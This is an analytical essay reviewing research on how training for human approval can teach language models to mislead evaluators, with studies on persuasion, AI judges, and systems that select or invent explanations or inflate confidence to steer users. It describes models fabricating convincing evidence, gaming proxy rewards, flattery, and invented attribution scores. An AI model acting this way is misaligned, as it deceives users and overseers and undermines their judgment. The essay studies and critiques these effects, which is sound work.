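In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three rewards. The *oracle reward* measures what developers want, such as a correct answer. Establishing it may take several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training. The *human reward* is the verdict of one person with limited time, who may overlook subtle errors or favor answers that are long, assertive or flattering. The *proxy reward* is a cheap automatic substitute for that verdict, usually the reward model's score.

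Training directly raises only the proxy. Sometimes the output is obviously bad and people reject it. For example, a model rewarded by an automatic score for summaries learned to write barely readable ones. It is worse if the proxy and human approval both rise but correctness doesn't, because developers who check a few examples by hand may be fooled too.

### What an approval reward pays for

With p, h and f as before, the share of outputs that people approve is

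approval = p·h + (1 − p)·f

whereas team accuracy is p·h + (1 − p)(1 − f). Both go up when people accept more right answers. But each extra point of f adds 1 − p points to approval and subtracts the same amount from accuracy.

In the earlier example, an explanation raised h from 85% to 92% and f from 60% to 80%. If the AI is right 80% of the time, approval rises by 9.6 points and accuracy by 1.6. If the AI is right 60% of the time, approval rises by 12.2 points and accuracy falls by 3.8. Training for approval would therefore reward this explanation more in the case where it lowers accuracy.

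A model that chooses the answer as well as the explanation can also gain approval by being right more often. Each extra point of p adds h − f points of approval, so the reward for being right depends on the judge's discrimination. Suppose the model in the same example is right 60% of the time and gives no explanation. Being right ten points more often would add 2.5 points of approval, but getting people to accept wrong answers ten points more often would add 4. Once the explanation has cut discrimination from 0.25 to 0.12, the same improvement in correctness adds only 1.2 points, so successful persuasion also weakens the incentive to be right. With a judge who accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, that improvement would add 8.5 points.

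### The prosecutor and the judge

People who know that someone is trying to persuade them can allow for it, and economists have worked out how much this protects them. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order, but must report the result honestly.

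Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. A perfect investigation would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for 3/7 of innocent defendants. It then points to guilt in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases. Half of those defendants are guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that a judge who is indifferent does what the prosecutor wants.)

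| Investigation | Convictions | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Perfect | 30% | 100% |
| Best for the prosecutor | 60% | 70% |

Out of every 100 defendants, the judge convicts all 30 who are guilty but also 30 who are innocent, so the gain and the loss cancel out. In the terms used above, the prosecutor is an AI that always recommends conviction and is right 30% of the time. The investigation raises h from 0 to 1 and f from 0 to 3/7, so p·Δh and (1 − p)·Δf are both 0.3. If the prosecutor raised f any further, a report of guilt would be wrong more often than right, and the judge would stop convicting.

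Persuasion leaves this judge no better off, but also no worse off, because she knows how the prosecutor designed the investigation and could always ignore it. If she instead believed every report of guilt, a prosecutor free to report guilt every time would win every case, and she would be right only 30% of the time. Persuasion does harm on average only if the listener misjudges how the speaker selects or presents the evidence.

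### Do people discount enough?

Misunderstanding the evidence does not always lead a listener to worse decisions. *Misinterpreted Persuasion* (Sun, 2024) models a listener who sometimes mistakes one signal for another. If the listener allows for such errors, the speaker is worse off and the listener is not. If the listener is unaware of them, the listener makes worse decisions and the speaker benefits. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) considers a wider range of reasoning errors. A persuader does best with a listener who adopts any suggested belief, but some errors make persuasion harder. In one example, a customer who is biased against a product may make better purchases on average than an unbiased one.

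Laboratory experiments suggest that people are not skeptical enough when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015), one player received a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or withhold it. A second player then guessed the number. The first player earned more for higher guesses, and the second for more accurate ones. In theory, the second player should guess 1 when the number is withheld, because anyone with a higher number would gain by revealing it. But people guessed too high. They made fewer mistakes over time when they learned the true number right after each round, but improved much more slowly, if at all, with less direct feedback. An explanation that leaves out unfavorable evidence, such as the fact that a mole hasn't changed in twenty years, can lead people into the same error.

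Feedback matters in conversations with AI too. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss a series of difficult two-answer questions with a language model that argued for one of the answers. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model with a record of being right persuaded them 67% of the time, and one with a record of being wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and Jones and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model were equally persuasive. Flattery was the tactic most closely associated with persuading participants.

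The people who rate outputs for RLHF may be like study participants who got no feedback. If nobody tells them which of the answers they approved were wrong, they have little chance to learn how the model's explanations mislead them.

### A direct test

Wen and colleagues ran the first direct test of whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. They used two small language models with about 7 billion parameters each. One chose between two answers to questions about long passages and argued for its choice. The other wrote Python programs to solve competition problems.

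They trained the reading model separately with two reward models. One was trained on earlier human judgments of such arguments, and the other on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two models. For programming, the proxy reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

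Evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. For the reading task, 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could see the passage and had three minutes per question. For programming, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and proxy reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted (f) |
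|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. If we treat it as constant, the approval and error figures imply that almost all of the additional approval went to wrong outputs. As a share of all outputs, wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by about 11, 8 and 14 percentage points. Correct outputs that they accepted fell by 5 points in the first setting, rose by 1 in the second and stayed the same in the third.

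In the first setting, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training, whereas people who fully discount a persuasive argument should do no worse than chance. The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, so a few gullible evaluators don't explain the result. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, since evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the programs produced after training.

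The evaluators' comments suggest how training changed the outputs. Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. It supported one wrong answer with invented economic statistics. Training thus removed the kind of contradictions that helped people resist wrong answers in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. One program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 27% of the full set.

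Wen and colleagues also trained both models with a reward for correctness. The models became more accurate, and f rose much less than with the proxy rewards. But the reading model's explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often said they were unsure. A reward that depends only on the answer gives a model no incentive to explain it well, so some researchers have trained models against a verifier that must check the answer.

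### What the critics found

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, reanalyzed the code and found that neither reading setup gave the model a realistic chance to earn its reward by being right. The reward models never saw the passage, so they could judge only how good an argument sounded. The language model saw only the first few hundred words of it. In a check using GPT-4o, about 87% of the shortened passages did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues ran the original setup themselves, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

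They then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned step by step before answering. Both Llama 3.1 and the reward model saw the whole passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it fell from about 52% to 50%.

This fits the approval formula. A judge who can't see the passage can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, so being right adds almost nothing to the reward, and a model that can't see the passage has no way to be right more often. Persuasion is then the only way to raise the reward. With the passage restored, the same kind of approval reward made the model much more accurate.

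Chandna and colleagues state that the missing text fully explains why the proxy reward rose while accuracy fell. But when they removed the text again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance rather than falling, so the choice of model or the step-by-step reasoning must also have played a part. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation, so we don't know whether the more accurate model's remaining errors had also become more convincing. That could easily happen because a model can raise both p and f.

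The programming result is less affected. The setup cut off about a third of the problems and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

In a reply included in the same version, Wen and colleagues argue that cutting off long inputs is common in practice, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate raters without time to check long documents. The second point has some merit, since an evaluator could read perhaps a fifth of a typical passage in three minutes. But their evaluators could search the passage for a quotation, which the reward model could not, and Wen and colleagues did not disclose either restriction in the paper. The experiment is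 good evidence of what happens when the judge can't check the answer and the model can't find it, but much weaker evidence about RLHF in general.

### Persuasiveness and factual accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger set of experiments, in which researchers deliberately trained language models to persuade. They had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with models that argued for an assigned position, and measured how far people's opinions moved. They also used another model to rate the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

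In one method, a reward model learned from 56,283 conversations to predict changes in opinion and then chose the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With two open models, this moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In a second method, the models learned to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. This made their claims 4.9 points more accurate but did not make the models significantly more persuasive.

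Other changes had larger effects. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions 3.5 points more than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI has not disclosed what changed between them, so the cause could be something other than training for approval. Of the instructions, telling models to use facts and evidence made them most persuasive, but it reduced the March version's accuracy from 78% to 62%.

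False claims don't seem to make models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more. In the most persuasive conditions, the models made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. Rewarding persuasion seems to encourage models to make more claims, and they become less accurate as they do. Because the questions were political, the experiments can't show whether people ended up with more mistaken opinions.

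### AI judges

Developers increasingly use AI models in place of human raters, and explanations can sway these models too. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as judges of answers to 180 questions about images such as medical scans and charts. The answers came from another model, which got 84 right and 96 wrong. The judges saw the image and the answer, with or without an explanation.

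| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted (h) | Wrong answers accepted (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.7% | 57.6% |
| Plain justification | 87.4% | 70.3% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 88.3% | 71.4% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 87.4% | 70.1% |

Using the signal detection measures described earlier, Cai and colleagues found that explanations made the judges more willing to accept answers but did not clearly change their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, which does not reflect the much larger rise in f. Plain justifications raised approval by about 12 points, although the answers were the same. A model trained on these judges' approval would therefore earn a higher reward just for adding a plausible explanation.

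The content of the explanation mattered. Generic text and explanations borrowed from other questions made the judges more likely to reject answers, slightly in some cases and much more in others. Adding persuasive rhetoric to a plain justification had no further effect. Knowing the answer only partly protected the judges. On a set of easy questions, 93% of which the judges could answer themselves, persuasive arguments reduced the share of wrong answers they rejected from 84% to 77%.

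Two of the 14 judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers on the main set when they saw explanations, although explanations misled Luna on a second set. Telling judges to be conservative or to solve the problem first helped on average, but the benefit varied a lot between models. Cai and colleagues did not train any model on these verdicts, so their results show that the judges reward plausible explanations but don't measure how far a model would learn to exploit this.

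### When approval tracks quality

Defenders of approval training can reply that people usually prefer good answers to bad ones, and that this training has made models more useful. The rerun by Chandna and colleagues supports them, since a reward model based on ordinary users' preferences raised accuracy by 23 points. According to the approval formula, accuracy should rise when the judge can tell right answers from wrong ones and the model can find the right answer more easily than it can make a wrong one convincing. A doctor who can compare each stated reason with the lesion is better able to tell right answers from wrong ones than a doctor who sees only the text.

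Approval is a worse guide to quality when judges reward something else. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that human raters tended to prefer answers that matched a user's existing beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an excessively flattering update to GPT-4o. Chandna and colleagues criticize the experiment but accept that training on users' feedback has produced misleading models in practice. They distinguish this from training on the judgments of hired raters, who aren't asking their own questions and may have less reason to reward agreement.

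Training a model for approval can also make its evaluators less accurate. Wen and colleagues' evaluators judged 69% of the programs correctly before training, which might have seemed good enough to base a reward on. After training, the same group judged only 54% correctly. A developer would miss this drop by measuring h and f only on the original model's outputs, or by measuring only approval, which rose.

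## Choosing and adjusting explanations with a model of the user

Developers can also leave the AI unchanged and adjust which explanations people see or what those explanations contain. To do this, they train a *user model*, which predicts what people will decide when they see a given case and explanation. The system can then compare many possible explanations before it shows one. Its choice depends on the goal its developers set, such as getting people to decide correctly or to agree with the AI.

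### Learning which explanations help

Feng and Boyd-Graber (2022), in *Learning to Explain Selectively*, tested this idea with Quizbowl, a trivia game in which each question is a series of clues that get easier. The words appear one at a time, and players buzz as soon as they think they know the answer. Each player could always see an AI's current best guess. Around it, the system could show or hide five aids:

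- the AI's top five guesses, with its confidence in each;
- four similar questions from its training data;
- highlights on the important words of the question;
- highlights on the same words in the similar questions;
- a color signal that advised buzzing or waiting.

Some aids make sense only together, which left 20 possible combinations. A *contextual bandit* chose one for each question. This type of algorithm picks an option based on the situation, then uses the result to update its predictions. Because it gets no result for the other 19 combinations, it has to balance reusing combinations that have worked against trying ones it has rarely used. The algorithm used here, LinUCB, does this by adding a bonus to an option's predicted reward when the prediction is uncertain. Each player had a separate selector, which based its predictions on the question, the AI's confidence and the player's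 record so far.

The reward estimated how likely a correct answer was to beat an opponent. It was 0.3 for a correct answer halfway through the question but only 0.05 for one at the end. It was zero when a player gave the AI's wrong guess, so the selector was not rewarded for making wrong guesses convincing.

Twenty quiz enthusiasts played a tournament of 144 questions, and 20 crowdworkers answered 60 questions each on their own. In both groups, players with selected explanations scored higher than players who saw every aid, random combinations or only the color signal. The enthusiasts also outscored the AI playing alone. Crowdworkers who saw no explanations did far worse than the AI. Selected explanations brought them about level with it, but worked only slightly better than showing every aid.

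Crowdworkers could have matched the AI by copying it, but copying cannot explain how the enthusiasts beat it. The evidence is thin because each average comes from a handful of players and no enthusiast played without explanations. The selector also learned slowly. With the enthusiasts, it took about 60 questions to settle on highlights as the most helpful aid, as many as in a crowdworker's entire game.

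### Selecting for agreement with the AI

Fukuchi and Yamada (2024) chose a different goal in *User Decision Guidance with Selective Explanation Presentation from Explainable-AI*. Their participants traded one company's stock for 60 simulated days. Each day they placed a first order using only a price chart, then saw an AI's forecast with some explanations, and then placed a final order. The nine available explanations were a heat map and two sentences for each of three outcomes (the price rises, stays level or falls). Showing or hiding each one gives 2⁹ = 512 combinations.

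A separate program, trained to make money from the forecasts, worked out what the AI itself would order. The system then chose the combination x that minimized

| E[user's order given x] − E[AI's order] |

where the user model supplies the first term. This rewards agreement whether or not the AI is right, as training for approval does.

When the forecasts were right 75% of the time, participants who saw selected explanations followed the AI's orders more closely and earned more than those who saw all nine explanations or only those for the most likely outcome. When the forecasts were right a third of the time, which is no better than guessing, selection did not increase agreement, and participants earned less than those who saw all nine. These comparisons are rough because each group had only 30 to 40 people and the group with selected explanations took part after the others.

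Fukuchi and Yamada suggest that people noticed the bad forecasts and stopped following them. Traders can do that because they see the new price every day. A dermatologist who learns months later, or never, whether a mole was a melanoma would find it much harder.

### Changing the scores

Li and Yin (2024) changed the explanations themselves in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a text was biased, or whether it was toxic. The AI's accuracy ranged from 62% to 86%.

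The researchers collected decisions from 272 people who saw the AI's recommendation with LIME or SHAP scores, some of which were randomly altered. They then trained a small neural network, H, to predict each decision from the case x, the recommendation y (+1 or −1) and the scores e. They also gave the network the product of each feature and its score, to reflect how a high score draws attention to a feature. The network predicted between 65% and 79% of decisions correctly, depending on the task.

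To make a new explanation, they kept the network fixed and looked for scores e′ that would lead it to predict a chosen target decision t:

minimize L(H(x, y, e′), t), subject to sign(Σ e′ᵢ) = y

The loss L is small when the network assigns a high probability to the target decision. Gradient descent changes the scores in small steps, each in the direction that reduces L.

The constraint requires the sum of the scores to have the same sign as the recommendation, so that the explanation as a whole still supports it. This rules out very little. If the AI recommends "over $50,000" and the real scores are +0.5 for education, +0.3 for occupation and −0.1 for age, the constraint would also allow scores of −0.4, −0.3 and +0.8, which reverse every sign. The constraint also may not have worked as described. The penalty for breaking it jumps from 0 to 1, which leaves no slope for gradient descent to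 follow, so it could not have guided the search unless Li and Yin used a smoother version.

The search also started from random numbers instead of the real LIME or SHAP scores. The final scores therefore reflect what the network had learned about people and contain almost no information about how the AI reached its recommendation.

### Setting the target

To improve decisions, the system needs to steer people toward a target that is right more often than they are. Li and Yin set this target by combining the AI's recommendation with the judgment people make without help, using a method by Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers (2021). In its basic form, the method multiplies the AI's probability for each answer by how often people make the observed judgment when that answer is true.

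For example, suppose the AI gives a defendant a 60% chance of reoffending, but a person working alone would predict that the defendant won't reoffend. If people predict "won't reoffend" for 80% of defendants who don't reoffend and 30% of those who do, multiplying by the AI's probabilities gives weights of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for "won't reoffend" and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for "will reoffend". The target is "won't reoffend", with a probability of 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18) = 64%. People still see the AI's recommendation, "will reoffend", but with scores meant to make them reject it.

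On three of the four tasks, people who saw the new scores were significantly more accurate than people who saw LIME or SHAP scores. The exception was toxicity, where accuracy was already above 80%. Participants rated the new scores about the same as real ones for transparency, usefulness and trust. With a different target, the same method can make people's decisions less fair.

If the combined answer is better than the AI's, the system could recommend the combined answer instead. Li and Yin didn't show any group the combined answer, so we don't know whether the invented scores achieved anything that an honest recommendation would not have.

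### Steering without changing the text

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Text to Trust*, pursued the same kind of goal solely by selecting explanations. GPT-4 wrote a short analysis of how each feature of a case might have led to the AI's recommendation, without access to the AI's inner workings. Showing people all the analyses, or showing them in random order, did not make them significantly more accurate than showing only the recommendation.

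The researchers then trained a user model on how people's decisions changed as they read each analysis and agreed or disagreed with it. At each step, the system showed the analysis expected to do most to bring the user to the target, allowing for what it could show later. It stopped when nothing more would help. (For written explanations, Shu and colleagues instead use reinforcement learning to calibrate the text to human decisions.)

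People who saw the selected analyses accepted significantly fewer wrong recommendations than people who saw any other version, and did not reject significantly more right ones, so selection helped them tell right recommendations from wrong ones. They were also more accurate than most comparison groups, but on the reoffending task they were not significantly more accurate than people who saw only the recommendation.

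Selection can still be one-sided. About two-thirds of the analyses people saw supported the AI's recommendation when the target matched it, compared with 11% to 15% when it didn't. Li, Zhu and colleagues warn that someone with a harmful target could steer people in the same way.

### Inflating the AI's confidence

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, altered the AI's stated confidence instead of its explanations. Participants used a slider to answer two-choice questions, saw the AI's advice on the same scale, and could then move the slider again. They changed their answer about half the time, so the user model had one part that predicted whether a person would respond to the advice and another that predicted how far they would move the slider.

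If A is the AI's confidence expressed as log-odds, and positive for the recommended answer, the system displayed

1 / (1 + exp(−(αA + β)))

With α = 1 and β = 0, users see the AI's actual confidence. With α = 1 and β = 1, a confidence of 60% appears as 80%, and nothing appears below 73%. The researchers chose the α and β that gave the best final answers according to the user model.

Among British participants, the inflated confidence raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points on a task about the periods of paintings and 1.7 points on one about photographs of cities. The gain was significant across the American and British experiments (p = 0.009).

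This method works by persuasion. The formula keeps the AI's answers in the same order of confidence, so it adds no information about which ones are right. The method helped because people were following good advice too rarely. On the paintings, the advice was right 90% of the time, while people working alone were right 64%. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, standing in for an AI. Gains were larger on the two tasks with more accurate advice, as the formula for team accuracy predicts.

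Overconfidence made an AI's advice less helpful in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024). The AI was right 70% of the time, and people alone were right 65% of the time. Its advice raised people's accuracy by 11.9 points when its average confidence was also 70%, but by only 7.2 points when its average confidence was 80%. People gain less from following an AI more often when it is barely more accurate than they are. The researchers also simply raised the AI's confidence, without fitting it to how people respond.

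### Is this manipulation?

Li and Yin call what they do manipulation, and it fits a common definition. Susser and colleagues, quoted in *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), define online manipulation as changing people's decisions through deception or trickery, by changing the options they perceive or how they perceive them. The definition does not require a bad motive. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), manipulation is morally problematic at least because it fails to respect the user's autonomy, even if it does no harm.

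Invented scores can also do practical harm even when they lead to the right decision. Suppose the AI calls a harmless mole a melanoma because of its irregular border, and the system highlights a ruler in the photograph so that the dermatologist will reject the diagnosis. The dermatologist rightly rejects it but now believes that rulers cause the AI to make errors. The dermatologist may then reject good advice whenever a ruler is in view, or engineers may search for a fault that doesn't exist. Invented scores might also teach a trainee something false about melanomas, as mismatched explanations seem to do.

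Users have little chance of noticing that the scores have been altered. Li and Yin conclude from the similar ratings that people generally don't notice. Ratings test this only indirectly, but participants saw only one kind of explanation, so they had no genuine scores to compare with the altered ones.

Defenders of these methods can reply that no display is neutral. *The Influence of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Franklin, 2022) points out that every environment influences behavior to some extent, even when people are unaware of it. Someone has to decide which features to highlight and in what order, and it seems perverse to ignore what is known about the effects of those choices. Li, Zhu and colleagues add that standard explanation methods often describe the model poorly and can contradict one another. They argue that the AI's exact reasoning might not matter if the aim is a better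 decision.

This reply works well as a defense of selecting explanations, but poorly as a defense of inventing scores. Designers can't avoid influencing people, but they can avoid saying that a feature mattered when it didn't. LIME and SHAP may be inaccurate, but they are at least meant to describe the model. *Reaching the last mile?* (2026), a paper on chatbots that support patients, makes a similar distinction. It counts a suggestion as a nudge only if, among other things, its purpose is clear and it makes no fabricated claims. By that standard, a system could choose among genuine explanations if it told users how it chose them. Guo and colleagues suggest choosing explanations for their human-complementary value, which doesn't require a target decision.

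### When the target is wrong

The argument from results also depends on the target. As a simple model, suppose that people's accuracy without steering is A₀, that the target is right with probability q, and that steering replaces a share s of people's decisions with the target, regardless of who is right. Accuracy becomes

(1 − s)·A₀ + s·q

Steering then helps only if q is greater than A₀. Li and Yin checked that the target beats the AI alone and the person alone, but the two together may already do better than the target. If people are right 80% of the time and the target 85%, steering half of their decisions raises accuracy to 82.5%. If the target's accuracy falls to 70%, perhaps because a hospital starts using a different camera, the same steering lowers accuracy to 75%, and a system that steers people more effectively would lower it further.

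The combined target is also less useful when the person and the AI tend to make the same mistakes, or when one is far more accurate than the other. Li, Zhu and colleagues recommend testing the target on pilot data first. If it is no better than the more accurate of the two, they suggest steering people to always follow the AI or always ignore it, though the explanation then no longer helps people judge individual cases.

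Steering also works against anything the dermatologist knows that the target leaves out, such as that a mole has not changed in twenty years.

In *Should XAI Nudge Human Decisions with Explanation Biasing?* (2024), Fukuchi and Yamada argue that people remain free to resist. They analyzed a similar trading experiment, in which a robot emphasized selected explanations with its voice and gestures, and sorted the 51 participants into four groups by how they traded. One group followed the AI closely and earned the most, while 11 "contrarians" at first traded against it and earned the least. Fukuchi and Yamada take this variety as a sign that the method respects freedom of choice. But they had set their statistical method to find four groups, and people may trade differently for many reasons. The experiment also had no unreliable AI, so it can't show whether freedom to resist protects people when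 the target is wrong.

### Disclosure and consent

In a second experiment, Li, Yang and colleagues told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or neither, and let them practice with feedback on each answer. The number who recognized that the AI was overconfident rose from 11 of 42 to 31 of 42. They followed less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, and the AI's help did not improve their accuracy significantly more than before. They had come to distrust the AI's answers as well as its stated confidence, although the answers were as accurate as before.

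Telling users how a system works is a particular problem for methods that rely on distortion. If users knew the exact formula that Vodrahalli and colleagues used, they could work out the true confidence, and the inflated number would lose its effect. If they knew only that the number was inflated, they might discount it too much. Vodrahalli and colleagues accept that their system can mislead users and say that it is not ready for practical use. Methods that select what to show should be less affected by disclosure, since a quiz player who learns that the system shows whatever has helped most so far has no false belief to correct.

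What to disclose is also disputed. Fukuchi and Yamada did not show traders the order the AI favored, because they thought hiding it would leave traders more autonomy. This may have put less pressure on traders, but it also hid where the system was steering them, which they would need to know to resist it.

Users could instead consent in advance. A dermatologist might reasonably agree to use a system that adjusts its displays to prevent mistakes, if it were clear who sets the target and how often the target is wrong. Franklin notes that some people want help with the immediate task while others want to learn, so a hospital could let its doctors choose. But a dermatologist who had given general consent still wouldn't know which heat maps to disbelieve, and the patient, who is the one harmed by a wrong target, would not have consented.

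## Training a language model on human decisions

A system that chooses among finished explanations can do no better than the best of them. In October 2026, Shu and colleagues instead trained the language model that writes the explanations, using a method called HD-RL. It uses training cases with known answers and rewards explanations likely to lead people to those answers, whereas Li and Yin's altered scores steered people toward a target that could be wrong.

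### The task and the user model

Participants read a short social media post and decided whether a person or an AI had written it. The human posts came from Reddit and predated ChatGPT. For each one, the language model GPT-5.4 wrote a summary and then a new post based on the summary, which gave 4,520 posts in all. Below each post, participants saw a few hints about what to look for, such as informal words or neatly balanced sentences. Shu and colleagues left verdicts out of the hints because they expected a verdict to bias people's judgment. They wanted participants to check the post for these features.

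In the first stage, three leading language models wrote the hints, and 2,452 volunteers made 21,263 decisions, learning the right answer after each one. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, recognizing 61.2% of the human posts but only 41.2% of the AI posts.

Shu and colleagues used these decisions to train a user model, which estimates how likely a person is to answer "AI" after seeing a post and hints. A fixed copy of Qwen 3.6, an open-weight language model, converts the post and hints into 5,120 numbers. Five small neural networks each turn those numbers into a probability, and the user model averages the five probabilities. The researchers trained only the small networks, because a large model could easily overfit 21,263 decisions.

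On new posts, the user model predicted 71.0% of decisions correctly. A version given only the post was right 60.8% of the time, hardly better than the 60% or so from always predicting "human". The hints therefore seem to have influenced people's answers far more than the posts did.

The 71.0% figure looks too high, though. Shu and colleagues put the maximum at 72.9%, the share of decisions that match the majority answer for the same post and hints. But each majority comes from only about four decisions, including the one being predicted. If people gave the more common answer two-thirds of the time, the majority among four would match about 73% of the decisions, yet even a perfect user model should predict only about two-thirds of new decisions correctly. The later trial measured new people's decisions directly, so its result doesn't depend on the 71.0% figure.

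### The objective and the reward

For a post x by author y, the language model writes hints e, and a person who sees both gives an answer a. The objective is the expected utility of that answer:

J = E[ U(a, y) ]

Here U is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so J is the expected share of right decisions. Raising J raises what Guo and colleagues call the behavioral value of the hints.

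Asking people about every draft would take far too long, so the user model stands in for them during training. Let q be its estimate of the chance that a person will answer correctly. The reward is

r = max(1 + log q, −5)

with the natural logarithm. It is 0.89 for q = 0.9, 0.31 for q = 0.5 and −1.30 for q = 0.1. The floor of −5 applies only when q is below about 0.0025, and it stops a single extreme prediction from dominating the training.

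Two penalties reduce the reward. The first is 0.001 per token (a word or part of a word), so 100 extra tokens lower the reward as much as a fall in q from 50% to 45%. The second is 0.04 times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's word probabilities differ from those of the original Qwen 3.6. Without the second penalty, the model might learn to use odd wording that gets a high score from the user model but has no such effect on people.

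The training algorithm, *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), has the model write eight sets of hints for the same post. It then compares each reward with the group's average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm makes hints with a positive advantage more likely and hints with a negative one less likely. Suppose the model writes just three hints for an AI post:

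| The hint points to | q | Reward | Advantage | Advantage if the reward were q itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neatly balanced sentences | 0.9 | 0.89 | +1.00 | +1.22 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.5 | 0.31 | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| Raw emotion | 0.1 | −1.30 | −1.37 | −1.22 |

Both rewards rank the hints in the same order. But with the logarithm, even a hint that leaves people guessing becomes more likely, because its reward is so much higher than that of a hint that misleads nearly everyone.

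The logarithm also affects which hints the model should give when a post's author is uncertain. Suppose that, given the information available to the model, there is an 80% chance that an AI wrote the post. Accuracy is highest, at 80%, when the hints lead everyone to answer "AI". The expected log reward is highest when 80% of people answer "AI" and 20% answer "human", which lowers accuracy to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. This calculation ignores the penalties and the rescaling within groups, but it suggests that the logarithm can reduce accuracy in exchange for fewer badly misleading hints. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the reward differs from their real objective and recommend comparing it with q itself.

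### The trial

Shu and colleagues compared four versions of Qwen 3.6, all of which wrote hints in the same format. The first was trained with HD-RL. The second was trained the same way, except that Qwen 3.6 made all 21,263 decisions in place of the participants. The third used a form of approval training, in which Qwen 3.6 judged which of two sets of hints was better. The fourth wrote hints followed by a verdict and was rewarded only for the verdict, with +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong.

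They randomly assigned 693 people to the four arms and collected 7,455 decisions about 678 new posts. The accuracies below are estimates from a regression that allows for differences between people and between posts.

| Training signal | People | Accuracy on human posts | Accuracy on AI posts | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decisions (HD-RL) | 230 | 66.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% |
| Simulated decisions | 136 | 61.8% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
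| An AI judge's preferences | 208 | 57.6% | 44.3% | 51.0% |
| The model's own verdicts | 119 | 61.0% | 48.1% | 54.6% |

The 95% confidence interval for HD-RL is 60.4% to 66.8%, and HD-RL's advantage over each of the other arms is significant (p ≤ 0.001). People also got better at telling the two kinds of post apart, and didn't just answer "AI" more often. With HD-RL's hints, they gave that answer 27 percentage points more often for AI posts than for human ones. The gap was 10 points with simulated decisions, 9 with verdict training and 2 with preference training. Still, people who saw HD-RL's hints mistook a third of the human posts for AI, which would be a serious problem for a teacher checking essays.

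The AI judge in the preference arm had instructions to pick the hints that would best help someone identify the author. But for 84% of AI posts, it chose the wrong kind of hint, one about features that people associate with human writing, such as informality or mistakes.

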